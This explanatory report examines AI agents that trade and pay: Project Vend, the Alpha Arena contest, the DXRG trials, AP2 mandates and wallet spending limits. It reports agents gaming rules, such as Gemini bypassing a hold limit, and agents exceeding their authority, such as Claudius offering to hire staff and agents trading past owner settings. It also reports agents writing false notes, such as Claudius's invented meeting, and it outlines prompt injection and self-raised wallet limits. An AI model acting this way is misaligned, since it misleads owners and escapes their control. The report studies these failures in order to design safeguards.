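Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both meant losing all the revenue from a sale. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, and an agent is a poor check on another that tends to make the same mistakes.

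Both agents were still easy to persuade. Claudius tried to hire an employee as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. An engineer proposed fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, and Cash suggested $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price. If the market price rose to $0.80, the shop would owe $60. Cash was ready to go ahead until another employee explained that a 1958 law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. A limit on payments would not have stopped this contract, because neither side pays anything when they agree to it.

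### Six models on a crypto exchange

Nof1's contest, Alpha Arena, ran for just over two weeks and ended on 3 November 2025. According to Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies on Hyperliquid and could use leverage. Perpetual futures are contracts that follow an asset's price and have no expiry date. At a leverage of 20, $500 of collateral supports a $10,000 position, so a price fall of about 5% uses up the collateral.

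Every two to three minutes, each model received the same instructions along with current prices, technical indicators and the state of its own account. It got no news and no record of its earlier decisions beyond the positions it still held. It could buy, sell short, hold or close a position, and nobody at Nof1 intervened. For each trade, the model had to give a size, leverage, a short reason, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an exit plan.

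On 19 October, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about $10,260 in its account and used 20x leverage to buy 0.62 bitcoin, worth about $67,000. It planned to sell at $111,000 for a profit or at $106,361 for a loss of about a tenth of its account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, it answered "hold" 443 times in a row. The price then reached $111,000, and the trading software automatically closed the position for a gain of about $1,840 before fees.

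Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* gives the final results:

| Model | Profit or loss on $10,000 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +$2,232 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +$489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$3,081 |
| Grok 4 | −$4,531 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −$5,671 |
| GPT-5 | −$6,267 |

ForkLog agrees on the first two but reports a larger loss for Claude, about $4,200. By Protos's figures, the six models together lost 28% of the $60,000 Nof1 put up.

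Protos gives trading costs for only two of the models. Qwen paid $1,654 in fees and would otherwise have made a profit of $3,886. Gemini made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees, almost a quarter of its loss. Fees had mattered even more in test runs before the contest, because the models kept taking tiny gains that the fees wiped out. Nof1 responded by encouraging fewer, larger positions and introducing leverage, so the size of the later losses partly reflects its design.

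The ranking is weak evidence about which model trades best. On 27 October both Qwen and DeepSeek had doubled their money, but a week later most of that gain was gone. Claude made only 38 trades. If its true chance of winning a trade was 30%, luck alone could easily have produced a win rate between 15% and 45%, and Protos reports win rates between 25% and 30% for all six models. Cryptocurrencies also tend to rise and fall together, so 38 trades provide less evidence than 38 independent bets would.

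A low win rate does not prove that a trader is bad, either. If the average win is *R* times the average loss, the trader breaks even when:

- win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + *R*)

A trader whose wins are three times as large as the losses needs to win only a quarter of the time.

Nof1 saw the same trading habits in several test runs, which makes the evidence for them stronger. Claude rarely bet on falling prices. Qwen took the largest positions and reported the most confidence, while GPT-5 reported the least confidence. Reported confidence seemed unrelated to results.

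For Season 1.5, the next round, Nof1 provided $320,000, added two models and moved to American shares, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off*. ForkLog reported that Grok 4.20 returned 12% and was the only model in profit on 8 December 2025. Its predecessor had lost 45% a month earlier. The market and the model version had both changed, so this was not a repeat of the first contest, but the difference in results is another reason not to read much into a single ranking.

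### Larger trials and newer models

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) contains the largest record of agents trading for customers. The researchers work for DXRG, which built the two systems they studied, though their findings are unflattering to the company.

In DXRG's system, users put real ether into 3,505 accounts, and agents built on a Qwen model traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies for three weeks in February and March 2026. The median account kept about half its value, and 16% made a profit. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, so buying and then selling cost 4.6%, which made it hard for anyone to profit. Nof1 had traded its own money, but here the users bore the losses.

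In the second system, hundreds of agents traded on Hyperliquid from June 2026, mostly with pretend money at live prices. By late July they had lost $217,000. Over four days in August they won 41% of their trades, compared with 50% for a sample of ordinary Hyperliquid traders. In one week, 15% of the agents' accounts made money, compared with 53% of the ordinary traders'. The simulation charged them nothing for moving the price or for holding leveraged positions overnight, so the agents could have done worse in real trading.

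A better model might not have helped much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from these trials to several leading models and found no clear difference in the quality of their decisions. But the models differed sharply in how often they repeated a choice when given the same situation again.

*Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of the newest models on research rather than live trading. Each model developed a strategy for mainland Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, and the researchers then ran it unchanged on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat an equal investment in every share. The models' training data may well have covered 2024, which would, if anything, have helped them. *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) ran a contest from November 2025 in which models traded American shares with simulated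 money, and found that models that explain finance well often trade badly.

Buyers of "AI agent" cryptocurrencies lost $191.7 million overall across more than 1,900 projects, according to a study by Yu, Zhao and Sui summarised in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026). These losses can't all be attributed to trading by AI agents, because for many of the projects examined there was no clear evidence that an agent was trading.

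Some of the early failures have become less common, mostly because people changed the software around the model. Claudius stopped losing money on most sales once it could see what its stock had cost. Before Alpha Arena, several models misread prices listed from newest to oldest, even with a note explaining the order. Nof1 solved this by reversing the list. Trading results have remained weak into 2026. It is less certain whether the latest models are still as easy to talk into a bad deal, since the last model used in Project Vend's second phase was from 2025.

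### Do agents keep to financial instructions?

In one test before Alpha Arena, Nof1 allowed a model to answer "hold" no more than three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the limit, wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't hold again, and used a separate command to update its trading plan. It then went back to holding, which defeated the rule's purpose while following its wording.

A rule in the prompt can also change what an agent writes without changing what it does. Barton and colleagues told agents to work out, before each trade, how far the price could move before the exchange would liquidate the position. The agents did so in only 45% of cases, and their positions were the same size whether or not they did. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of the positions for which an agent had stated the distance and 1.2% of the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the liquidations.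 Barton and colleagues think the agents tended to state it when they were about to trade aggressively.

The agents generally did little to adjust for risk. Their median leverage was 5x whether a coin's price typically moved 0.3% or 1.75% an hour. The exchange liquidated 0.7% of positions in the calmest sixth of cases and 4.3% in the most volatile sixth. The owner's risk slider setting affected leverage more than market conditions did.

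Even a slider may not limit an agent's trading. In DXRG's first system, agents on the lowest activity setting traded more when their owners insisted on it in written instructions, but stayed within the range for that setting. In the second, written instructions often overrode the slider, and agents traded far more often than their owners had set. Both systems had the same five sliders, so an owner could not have told from the screen which system would keep agents within their settings.

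Instructions can also fail before any trading starts, when a model turns an idea into a working strategy. *AlphaOpsBench* (2026) gave models rough ideas for trading in prediction markets, where people bet on events, and asked for complete strategies. One method produced a valid strategy in 35 of 180 attempts and another in 20. Repeated attempts at the same task differed substantially in economic choices that the idea had left open. Yet 99% of the test runs on historical data finished without breaking down, so code that runs may still not do what its owner asked for.

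Naja and colleagues, who work for Hygentra, a company that sells trading agents, report more encouraging figures. They examined 2,627 positions that four of its agents took between February and August 2026, 18% of which involved real orders. Each agent set a stop, the price at which it would close a losing trade, and 97.5% of the total losses stayed within those stops. The one agent that lost money also kept to its rules.

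That result reflects Hygentra's software more than the model. The model chose the stop, but a separate program closed the position when the price reached it, so the model could not reverse the decision. From 13 to 25 August, a configuration flag switched off the program's automatic stops, a fault that resembles the reused flag at Knight Capital.

A rule in the prompt influences an agent but does not guarantee compliance, and other text the agent reads can redirect it. A binding limit must be enforced outside the model, for example by a wallet with spending rules. In Alpha Arena, the firmest limit on each model's losses was the $10,000 in its account.

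### What the logs could explain

Nof1 published the market and account data each model received, but not the standing instructions all six shared. Anyone could check the trades against Hyperliquid's public records. It was therefore easy to establish which model had made a trade and what data it had received.

The models' reasons were less clear. Before Claude bought the bitcoin on 19 October, it wrote that the price was rising strongly and that it had to keep strictly to its risk limits. It then proposed committing 40% of its available cash at a leverage of 20, without explaining either number. The instructions covered position sizes but were unpublished, so outsiders can't tell how much they influenced the choice. Claude was using a leverage of 8 on another position at the time, and it could have given the same reasoning for a trade a quarter of the size. When Gemini tried to get around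 the holding rule, the short explanation it gave for changing its plan did not match its longer reasoning.

An agent's own notes can be false. On 31 March 2025 Claudius reported a conversation with a woman at Andon Labs who did not exist, and said it had signed a contract in person at the Simpsons' address. The next day it promised to wear a blue blazer and a red tie while delivering goods. When employees objected, it tried to e-mail Anthropic's security staff. It then wrote in its notes that security had met with it and explained that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke, but no such meeting took place. Claudius went back to normal, and Anthropic still does not know what caused the episode.

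Comparing many decisions can reveal causes that the stated reasons leave out. DXRG's agents saw a list of the three coins that had risen most. They bought the third coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were in much the same market position. An agent explaining a single purchase would be unlikely to mention the list's influence.

Barton and colleagues also looked for warning signs inside a model. The model that made the trades ran on another company's servers, so they examined a smaller model as it processed the same text. When they used its internal signals to flag the riskiest tenth of the orders, they caught 71 of 205 liquidations, compared with 57 using ordinary data such as market conditions. The improvement appeared only after the smaller model had read the order itself. The method might therefore help screen orders before they are sent,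 but it can't explain why the trading model wrote them.

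## Signed payment mandates: proving what an agent was authorised to buy

A customer says she asked a shopping agent for running shoes, but it bought hiking boots. The bank's record shows only the shop, amount, date and card, so it would look the same if the agent had bought running shoes from that shop at the same price. The agent may have made a mistake, or the customer may have changed her mind and blamed the agent. Telling which happened requires a record of what she authorised, made before the purchase and hard to alter afterwards.

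Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a common format for such records. Payments Dive reported that it had dozens of partners, including Adyen, Mastercard, PayPal and Worldpay. Google has since donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its passwordless login standards. The details here come from version 0.2, as described in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and its core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*.

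### How a mandate works

In AP2, a mandate is a digitally signed document. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the document, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If even one digit of the document changes after signing, the check fails. AP2 links its documents through hashes, which are short codes computed from a document's contents. Two different documents practically never produce the same hash, so a mandate can use one to identify a specific basket of goods.

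The specification assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent and language model as a potential attacker. The customer gives her approval on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software. Ordinary software must also do all the checking, at the merchant, the merchant's payment processor and the credential provider, which supplies the means of payment and might be a digital wallet. One company may play several of these roles.

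AP2 has two modes. In the first, the customer sees the finished basket and signs for it. This leaves little doubt about what she approved, but it is close to ordinary online shopping. In the second, the agent buys while she is away, so she has to sign a set of conditions instead of a basket.

### One purchase, field by field

Suppose a customer types on Monday, "Buy me some cool red shoes in my size by Friday, for no more than $200." The agent searches a shop and drafts two "open" mandates, which set conditions for a basket that does not exist yet. The merchant checks the checkout mandate, which covers the goods. The credential provider and payment processor check the payment mandate, which covers the money. According to UCP, a companion standard for online shopping, the checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds.

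The customer approves both on the trusted surface, perhaps with a fingerprint, and leaves. When the agent has chosen a pair, the merchant signs the basket. The agent then signs two "closed" mandates, which tie the customer's conditions to that basket. With the price and the limit from AP2's own sample purchase, the records would look like this:

| Record | Main contents | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
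| Open checkout mandate | Codes of the acceptable shoes, quantity 1, permitted shop, agent's public key, expiry on Friday | The customer, or the agent's provider for her |
| Open payment mandate | Maximum of 20,000 cents, permitted shop, hash of the open checkout mandate, agent's public key, expiry on Friday | The customer, or the agent's provider for her |
| Basket | One pair at $199, delivery and return terms | The merchant |
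| Closed checkout mandate | Hash of the basket | The agent |
| Closed payment mandate | 19,900 cents, the shop, the card, hash of the same basket | The agent |
| Receipts | Success or error, order or payment number, hash of the closed mandate | The merchant and the payment processor |

The agent's public key is there so that a thief who copied an open mandate could not use it without the agent's private key.

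Before any money moves, the credential provider compares the payment with the customer's conditions. If they match, it releases a token, a substitute for the card details that is limited to this purchase. The provider would have to refuse a payment of $250 because the customer's limit is $200. The merchant makes a similar check on the goods. If the agent added a $1 tin of polish, the total would still be within the limit, but the merchant would have to reject the basket because polish is not on the list. A merchant that can't tell whether a basket meets the conditions can ask the customer to approve it herself.

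In a dispute, an investigator recomputes the hashes to confirm that the mandates, basket and receipts belong together. If the merchant had altered the basket after the sale, its hash would no longer match. But AP2 doesn't specify how long anyone must keep these records, how the investigator obtains them or how they should affect the outcome.

### Where the customer's words go

When a customer asks for something "cool", the agent has to turn that word into a list of product codes before she sees the mandate, because AP2 has no field for "cool". She can reject the list if she reads it, but if she approves it without reading, she has authorised whatever the agent took "cool" to mean.

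AP2's sample records "in my size" as women's size 9 within a product code. The product title in the open mandate leaves the size out, so a screen that displayed only titles would not show the customer if the size was wrong.

"By Friday" is harder to express. She probably wants the shoes to arrive by Friday, but the expiry date only stops the agent from buying them after Friday. Version 0.2 defines no condition for delivery. Developers can add new conditions, but software that does not recognise a condition has to treat it as unmet. This rule is safe, but it means a delivery condition would block the purchase at any shop that hadn't yet added support for it.

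An earlier version of AP2 had a field for the customer's own words. Its sample contained the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size", with an expiry time and a requirement that the purchase be refundable. The fields for merchants and products were empty. A merchant's software could not have checked whether shoes were cool, but the sentence would have helped a person deciding a dispute. Version 0.2 lists no such field. It would be better to include both a list for the software and the original sentence for people. The sentence might reveal private details, but AP2 already lets an agent show each party only the parts of a mandate that party needs.

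Software could also misread the payment limit. AP2's table of fields defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but an example below the table gives a maximum of 100.50. A checker that read a limit of 20,000 cents as 20,000 dollars would allow payments up to 100 times the intended limit. Citigroup's $444 billion basket also began with a number entered in the wrong unit.

### Buying the shoes twice

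If the mandates permit two shops, the agent could present them to both at once. Each basket would contain one listed pair and cost less than $200, so both could pass, and the customer would pay for two pairs. AP2 forbids the agent to use the same open mandate again unless it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. The credential provider, card network and payment processor may also refuse a second payment, but they don't have to.

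The protection therefore depends heavily on the agent's own software, even though AP2 treats agents as potential attackers. The documentation addresses this by having ordinary code control the signing key, so that the language model can only request a signature. Requiring the credential provider to refuse the second payment would be safer, because that check would work even if someone had tampered with the agent's software.

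For repeat purchases, the customer can set a budget and a maximum number of payments. The checker then has to keep a running total, as with the café owner's weekly limit.

### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to a particular key approved particular terms. Under AP2, that key can belong to the customer, who signs with a digital credential from an outside issuer, or to the company that provides the agent, which signs after the customer has approved the terms on its screen. The second arrangement is simpler to set up, but the signature is then the company's statement that the customer agreed. If she claims that the company's agent misled her, the main evidence against her comes from the company.

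Neither arrangement shows that the agent understood her. AP2 presents signed proof of intent as its answer to hallucinated purchases, and it works when a purchase falls outside the signed terms. It doesn't help when the mistake is in the terms, because the agent that misunderstood the customer also drafted them. An attacker who plants text on a product page might get a worthless pair of shoes onto the list, and her approval would then make the pair look like her choice. The documentation acknowledges that prompt injection can lead to poor purchases and claims only that the conditions limit the damage, here to $200 and one pair of shoes.

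The record can even weaken the customer's position. If she says that she never asked for these shoes, the merchant can produce the terms she approved, whereas without the record it would have little evidence to offer. Holding her to those terms is fair if she had a real chance to read them, and people are often bound by contracts they didn't read. But somebody who approves long lists of product codes several times a day will probably stop reading them, and approval is then weak evidence of what the customer wanted, as it was with The DAO's published terms.

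Of the four parts of accountability, mandates help most with attribution. They explain little because they record what the agent chose but not why. AP2 provides evidence to the payment networks but leaves questions of liability to them, and whether the customer gets her money back depends on payment law.

### x402: payment inside a web request

AP2 is elaborate for a purchase worth a cent. x402, a protocol from the crypto company Coinbase, is designed for software that buys small digital services. It takes its name from "402 Payment Required", a status code in HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Gong describes the sequence, which for an agent buying a share price would go like this:

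1. The agent requests the price from a data service.
2. The service replies that payment is required and gives payment instructions.
3. The agent sends a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency pegged to a currency such as the dollar.
4. An intermediary called a facilitator verifies and settles the payment.
5. The service returns the share price.

The agent needs no account with the data service, and nobody has to approve an invoice. The payment record can show that a wallet paid for a response, but not why the principal needed it. If a fault made the agent buy the same price quote 100,000 times at a cent each, every payment would be valid and the bill would be $1,000. Developers can combine x402 with AP2, whose sample code includes an x402 payment under conditions that the customer signed beforehand.

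### ERC-8004: registries of agents

AP2 is meant to constrain agents whether or not they are trustworthy. It leaves merchants to decide which agents to deal with. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum, is meant to help with that decision through public registries of identity, reputation and validation. An agent's operator can register it and describe its services, other parties can leave feedback, and validators can record checks of its work. The standard does not move money.

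A registry is useful only if its entries describe working agents, and Gong cites two studies from 2026 that cast doubt on whether they do. Xiong and colleagues found that many registrations were placeholders. Mafrur and Khusumanegara also found many registrations but little activity, and a small group of agents had most of the fuller records. The number of registered agents is therefore a poor measure of how many are doing business.

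Registration is also weak evidence of honesty. One person can easily create many identities and use them to give one another good feedback, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Feedback is more convincing when it comes with evidence of a real payment and a delivered service, though a fraudster could still pay himself.

### Card networks and live use

Mastercard and Visa announced their own schemes in 2025, called Agent Pay and Intelligent Commerce respectively. Both replace the card number with a token for the agent's use. The card networks start with an advantage over a new protocol because merchants already accept their cards and banks already handle card disputes.

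In March 2026 Santander, a Spanish bank, carried out an agent payment with Mastercard. The payment showed that the systems can work together, but it didn't test what happens when a customer says the agent bought the wrong thing, which is when the evidence matters.

Use of the open protocols still seems limited. AP2 describes purchases fully delegated to agents as something for "the near future", and its sample code works with simulated payment providers. Mao and colleagues judged that, in early 2026, AP2 had no widely adopted reference implementation, while x402 had some early users. They considered the Machine Payments Protocol, written by the payment company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, the most mature in operation.

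The developers of another proposed Ethereum standard counted more than $3 million of transactions made without escrow or verification on Virtuals, a platform for AI agents. This is one of the few figures for trade between agents, but nobody has audited it, and the developers were using it to argue for their own standard, which adds escrow and verification.

### Gaps that no single protocol closes

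Mao and colleagues compared eight protocols and interfaces across five areas of security: the integrity of the agent's reasoning, transaction authorisation, trust between agents, market manipulation and regulatory compliance. None of the eight covers all five. AP2, x402 and ERC-8004 were not designed to protect the agent's reasoning, so an attack on that reasoning can result in a payment with all the right signatures.

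Some of the gaps arise between steps. An agent may make a sound decision, but software may then convert the units wrongly, or a compromised plugin may change the payment details before anyone signs. Mao and colleagues recommend keeping the model away from the signing keys and binding the payment terms from the decision through to settlement. AP2's list of permitted shops would catch a payment to anyone not on the list, but not a switch from one listed shop to another.

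Other abuses are visible only across many payments. An agent could split a large transfer into smaller payments, each within its mandate and below the amount that a financial firm must report. A merchant who checks only one basket cannot detect this.

The comparison's broad outline is more reliable than its details. Mao and colleagues say that AP2 provides escrow, but escrow is not among the roles or mandates of version 0.2. They also say that ERC-8004 provides spending limits, whereas Gong describes it as a set of registries. Their main conclusion does not depend on either claim.

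### Know Your Agent

Banks must establish who their customers are. Gong proposes a similar discipline for firms that use agents, called Know Your Agent, with five checks:

- Identity: who operates the agent, and which person or firm stands behind it?
- Capability: what can it do, and with which model and tools?
- Authority: what may it do, with whose money, up to what amount and with which counterparties?
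- Provenance: which instruction, data and tool calls led to a given action?
- Recourse: who can pause the agent, revoke its authority or put things right?

Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority. An agent may be able to sign any transaction from a wallet even though its mandate covers only data purchases under $10. A firm also has to repeat the checks, because a new model or tool can change how the agent behaves even if its mandate stays the same.

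The provenance check needs records. Gong suggests an "evidence envelope" that ties together everything about one payment, and illustrates the need with an agent that monitors risk. The agent notices that some collateral has become volatile and decides to buy a faster price feed. It gets a quote, confirms that the seller is on an approved list and that the fee is under its limit, and pays. It then attaches the payment receipt to its risk report. The envelope for this purchase would contain:

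- the mandate, the budget and the version of the firm's policy in force
- the seller's identity and the quote
- the payment and a receipt for delivery of the data
- the entry that matches the payment to the firm's accounts
- the result of any referral to a person

AP2's records could supply the mandate, budget, seller, price and payment. They would not show that the goods arrived, because the merchant's receipt confirms only that the merchant accepted the order. They also leave out the firm's own policy and any later decision by its staff. The envelope need not be public, but the firm would need to be able to reconstruct it for auditors and, where required, supervisors.

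The envelope is still a proposal, and no common standard exists for this kind of evidence. An agent's own notes can be false, as Claudius's were, so as many of the envelope's entries as possible should come from the wallet, the seller and the firm's accounting system.

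## Wallet spending rules: what software can enforce on an agent

A signed mandate limits an agent only if a merchant or payment company checks it. An owner can also set limits in the agent's wallet, which blocks any payment that breaks them. Such rules can reliably cap how much an agent spends and restrict whom it pays, but they can't ensure that it spends well. Computer scientists have worked out fairly precisely which rules software can enforce in this way.

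### A limited key for the agent

Xia and colleagues point out that anyone with the private key to an ordinary Ethereum account can control it, and that the account can't run its own checks. An owner who gives this key to an agent can't restrict how the agent uses it or revoke it. The owner can only move the money elsewhere before the agent spends it.

Account abstraction makes the account itself a smart contract, whose code decides which requests to carry out. Under Ethereum's *ERC-4337*, the dominant standard, a payment goes through four steps:

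1. The agent signs a request that names the account, the action, the maximum fee and a sequence number, which prevents anyone from using the same request twice.
2. An operator called a bundler tests the request and packs it into a transaction, often with requests from other accounts.
3. A shared contract called the EntryPoint passes the request to the account, whose code checks the signature and any other conditions.
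4. If the check fails, the EntryPoint skips the request. Otherwise it calls the account to carry out the action.

The standard leaves the conditions in step 3 to whoever writes the account's code. A developer can make the account accept the owner's key for everything and a second key only for certain payments. The agent gets the second key, known as a session key because it normally works for a limited time. It might allow payments of up to $500 a day, in one stablecoin, to three data suppliers, for a week. For payments above $100, the account could require the owner's signature as well. The owner can revoke the key without moving the money, by telling the account to stop accepting it.

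An owner has to be able to revoke an agent's permissions even when the agent's requests are stuck, as some MakerDAO bots' transactions were in 2020. ERC-4337 allows several independent sequences of numbered requests, so the owner can reserve one for administration and use it without waiting for the agent's payments to go through.

Creating a simple account of this type uses 381,489 gas, about 18 times as much as an ordinary transfer, according to measurements that Xia and colleagues cite. EIP-7702, a recent upgrade, lets an ordinary account adopt contract code instead. The original private key still gives full control of the account, so the agent must never obtain that key.

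Apps also need a way to ask for a session key. *ERC-7715* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common format for apps to request limited permissions from a wallet. The wallet company MetaMask supports it. In one example, from MetaMask's *Use native token permissions*, an app may spend 0.001 ether a day, and the allowance resets each day. In another MetaMask example, an app may spend 0.05 ether in total within a week. That request includes a written justification next to the amount, but the amount sets the limit, so an owner who reads only the justification could grant more than it mentions.

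### Circle's agent wallet

Circle, which issues the dollar stablecoin USDC, offers a wallet for AI agents that lets the owner cap spending per transaction, per day, per week and per month. In an example from Circle, these caps are 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 USDC. An owner who sets no caps gets a default limit of 100 USDC a month. The owner can also list the addresses the agent may pay and the smart contracts it may use. Each list applies to only one blockchain, so an agent that works on several needs separate lists for each.

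To change a rule, the owner must enter a single-use code that Circle sends by e-mail. If the agent can read the inbox that receives the code, it could raise its own limit. An agent with e-mail access is a realistic case, since Coinbase, which offers a similar wallet, describes agents that log in with e-mailed codes.

Circle's documentation also describes a gap in these limits. On Ethereum, a wallet's owner can approve another address to withdraw a set amount later, and many exchanges require this approval before a trade. Circle counts the full amount against the caps when the agent submits the approval. But its list of permitted contracts covers only the contract the agent calls, which for an approval is the stablecoin's contract. Unless the owner adds a separate rule about recipients, the agent can approve any address to make withdrawals.

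An approval also stays valid after the rules change. If an agent approves a withdrawal of 500 USDC on Friday and the owner lowers the cap to 50 on Monday, the other party can still withdraw the 500, because the withdrawal doesn't go through Circle. The caps count only USDC and its euro equivalent, EURC. An agent that has exchanged its USDC for another token could send that token without the transfer counting toward the caps, unless the list of contracts prevents it.

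Circle enforces its rules on requests that pass through its own systems. According to Coinbase's *Introducing Agentic Wallets*, private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and never reach the language model. In both cases, the wallet's owner has to trust the company, much as a bank's customer does, but the company can fix a mistake. If the limit is in a smart contract instead, anyone can inspect the code and the limit doesn't depend on a company staying in business, but a bug may be impossible to correct, as The DAO's investors found.

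### When a check binds

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson set three conditions for this kind of check, which apply to wallets with little change. Every action must pass through the check, the program it controls must not be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The first condition is the hardest to meet, because money can leave a wallet in many ways. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file. Whoever writes the rule has to find every way of sending a message, including those "buried deep within the bowels" of the system. In a wallet, the equivalents include transfers, approvals and trades with an accomplice at a terrible price.

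The data behind a spending rule, including the day's running total, has to be protected from tampering along with the code. If the limit is in dollars and the wallet holds ether, the check also depends on an oracle to supply the price. When ether trades at $2,000, a $500 limit allows 0.25 ether, but if the oracle wrongly reports $200, the same limit allows 2.5 ether, worth $5,000. American brokers must keep their checks on orders under their own control for similar reasons.

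A spending cap is usually simple enough to verify, but the account must update the running total before it sends the money. Otherwise, it will have the same kind of bug as The DAO.

### Rules that show their violation

Schneider studied monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad must never happen. Any violation of such a rule happens at a definite step, and nothing afterwards can repair it.

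In the formal version, a run *s* is a sequence of actions, which may be endless, and *s*[..*i*] is its first *i* actions. A monitor can enforce a rule only if three things hold:

- There is a test for single runs, and a program satisfies the rule when each of its possible runs passes the test.
- If a finite run fails the test, so does every longer run that begins with it.
- If a run *s* fails, then some finite beginning *s*[..*i*] already fails.

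The monitor observes only one run, so it can't compare that run with others the program might have produced. It also can't know how the run will continue. If a run has broken the rule so far but might still recover, the monitor has to stop it, because the program might do nothing more and leave the rule broken. A monitor that needed infinitely many steps to detect a violation would never stop the run. Together, the conditions mean that whenever a run *s* breaks the rule, there is a step *i* such that every run beginning with *s*[..*i*] also breaks it.

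"Never above $500 a day" meets these conditions. A monitor needs only one number, *d*, for the amount spent so far today:

- at the start of each day, set *d* to 0
- for a payment of *x*, if *d* + *x* ≤ 500, allow it and add *x* to *d*
- otherwise, stop the program

If the agent has spent $480 and proposes to pay $30, the payment would break the rule whatever the agent did next. A wallet would normally refuse the payment and let the agent carry on. Schneider shows that letting monitors refuse an action instead of stopping the agent does not allow them to enforce any additional rules.

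"Act in the client's best interest" does not meet the conditions for software enforcement. If an agent sells a client's shares in January, the sale may look like a mistake until the agent uses the money to repay an expensive loan in March. Whether the agent got a good price depends on trades it could have made elsewhere, which are not in the record of its actions. That record may also leave out the client's health, family and plans.

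A firm can enforce a stricter substitute, such as a rule that the agent may buy only index funds charging less than 0.3% a year. This excludes some good investments along with the bad ones. A low-fee fund can also still be unsuitable for someone who needs the money next month. Schneider notes that the extreme case of a stricter rule forbids everything; for example, a wallet that never pays anyone satisfies every spending cap.

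Schneider's result also explains why limits did not help MakerDAO when its bots failed to bid. His example is a seller who has received payment. A monitor can stop the seller from doing anything other than provide the service, but the seller can still do nothing.

### Actions nobody can block

Even some safety properties can't be enforced, because a monitor can't stop every event. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) separates the actions a monitor can block from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a rule against logging in within three minutes of a failure, because it can block the login. It can't enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three minutes, because the violation occurs when the deadline passes, and the monitor can't stop time from passing.

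A wallet can't control market prices or the passage of time. It can block a new trade that would take a client's holdings over a limit, but it can't prevent a price change from doing the same.

### Monitors that hold back and add actions

A monitor that can change what a program does can enforce more policies than one that can only stop the program. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) describes a market where a customer who takes apples must pay for them. When the customer takes some, the monitor holds that action back, so that no one outside the system sees apples taken without payment. If the customer then pays, the monitor releases both actions together. If the customer does something else, the monitor gives a warning and cancels the purchase.

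*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows that this lets a monitor enforce rules that a run may break for a while, as long as it keeps returning to compliance. Formally, the rule must be one that an endless run obeys exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property fits this description, and so do rules about complete transactions, such as the one about apples. The monitor must also be able to decide whether any given finite run complies, and doing nothing must count as compliance.

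The gain comes from letting the monitor delay actions. In the 2002 paper, the monitor had to forward each permitted action immediately. Under that rule, the ability to add or remove actions gave no advantage if the program could produce any sequence of actions.

A wallet could use this method to make an agent hedge. It would hold back a purchase of foreign shares until the agent also submitted the matching currency trade, and then send both. It could also hold each payment until the agent had recorded it in the firm's accounts. But the method fails when the agent needs a reply from outside. If a supplier sends a quote only after receiving a deposit, the agent can't get the quote while the wallet holds back the deposit. A monitor also can't add an action that needs a signature from a key it doesn't have.

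| Financial duty | Can software enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Never spend more than $500 a day | Yes, by refusing the payment that would exceed the limit |
| Pay only approved suppliers | Yes, if the list covers every way of sending money |
| Buy foreign shares only with a currency hedge | Yes, if the software can hold the purchase back and send both trades together |
| Pay the rent by the first of the month | Not by blocking payments, though software with its own key and enough money could pay it |
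| Keep total holdings below $3,000 | Partly, because it can refuse new purchases but not price changes |
| Act in the client's best interest | No, though it can enforce narrower rules that prevent some bad decisions |

### Three caps and what gets past them

The choice of what to limit matters as much as the amount. In an invented example, an agent trades for a client who has $2,000 in a wallet. The agent can pay money into an exchange, which lets it hold positions worth ten times its collateral. The owner adds three rules one at a time:

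- limit on each payment: *x* ≤ 100
- limit on the day's payments: *d* + *x* ≤ 500
- limit on total exposure: *g* + *o* + *q* ≤ 3,000

Here *x* is the proposed payment and *d* is what the agent has already paid out that day. For the exposure limit, *g* is the full value of the open positions (including the borrowed part), *o* is the value of orders waiting to trade, and *q* is the value of the new order.

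| Rules in force | What a faulty agent can still do | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| $100 per payment | Send 20 payments of $100 within minutes | $2,000 |
| Also $500 a day | Pay $500 a day into the exchange for four days and build a $20,000 position | $2,000 if the price falls 10% |
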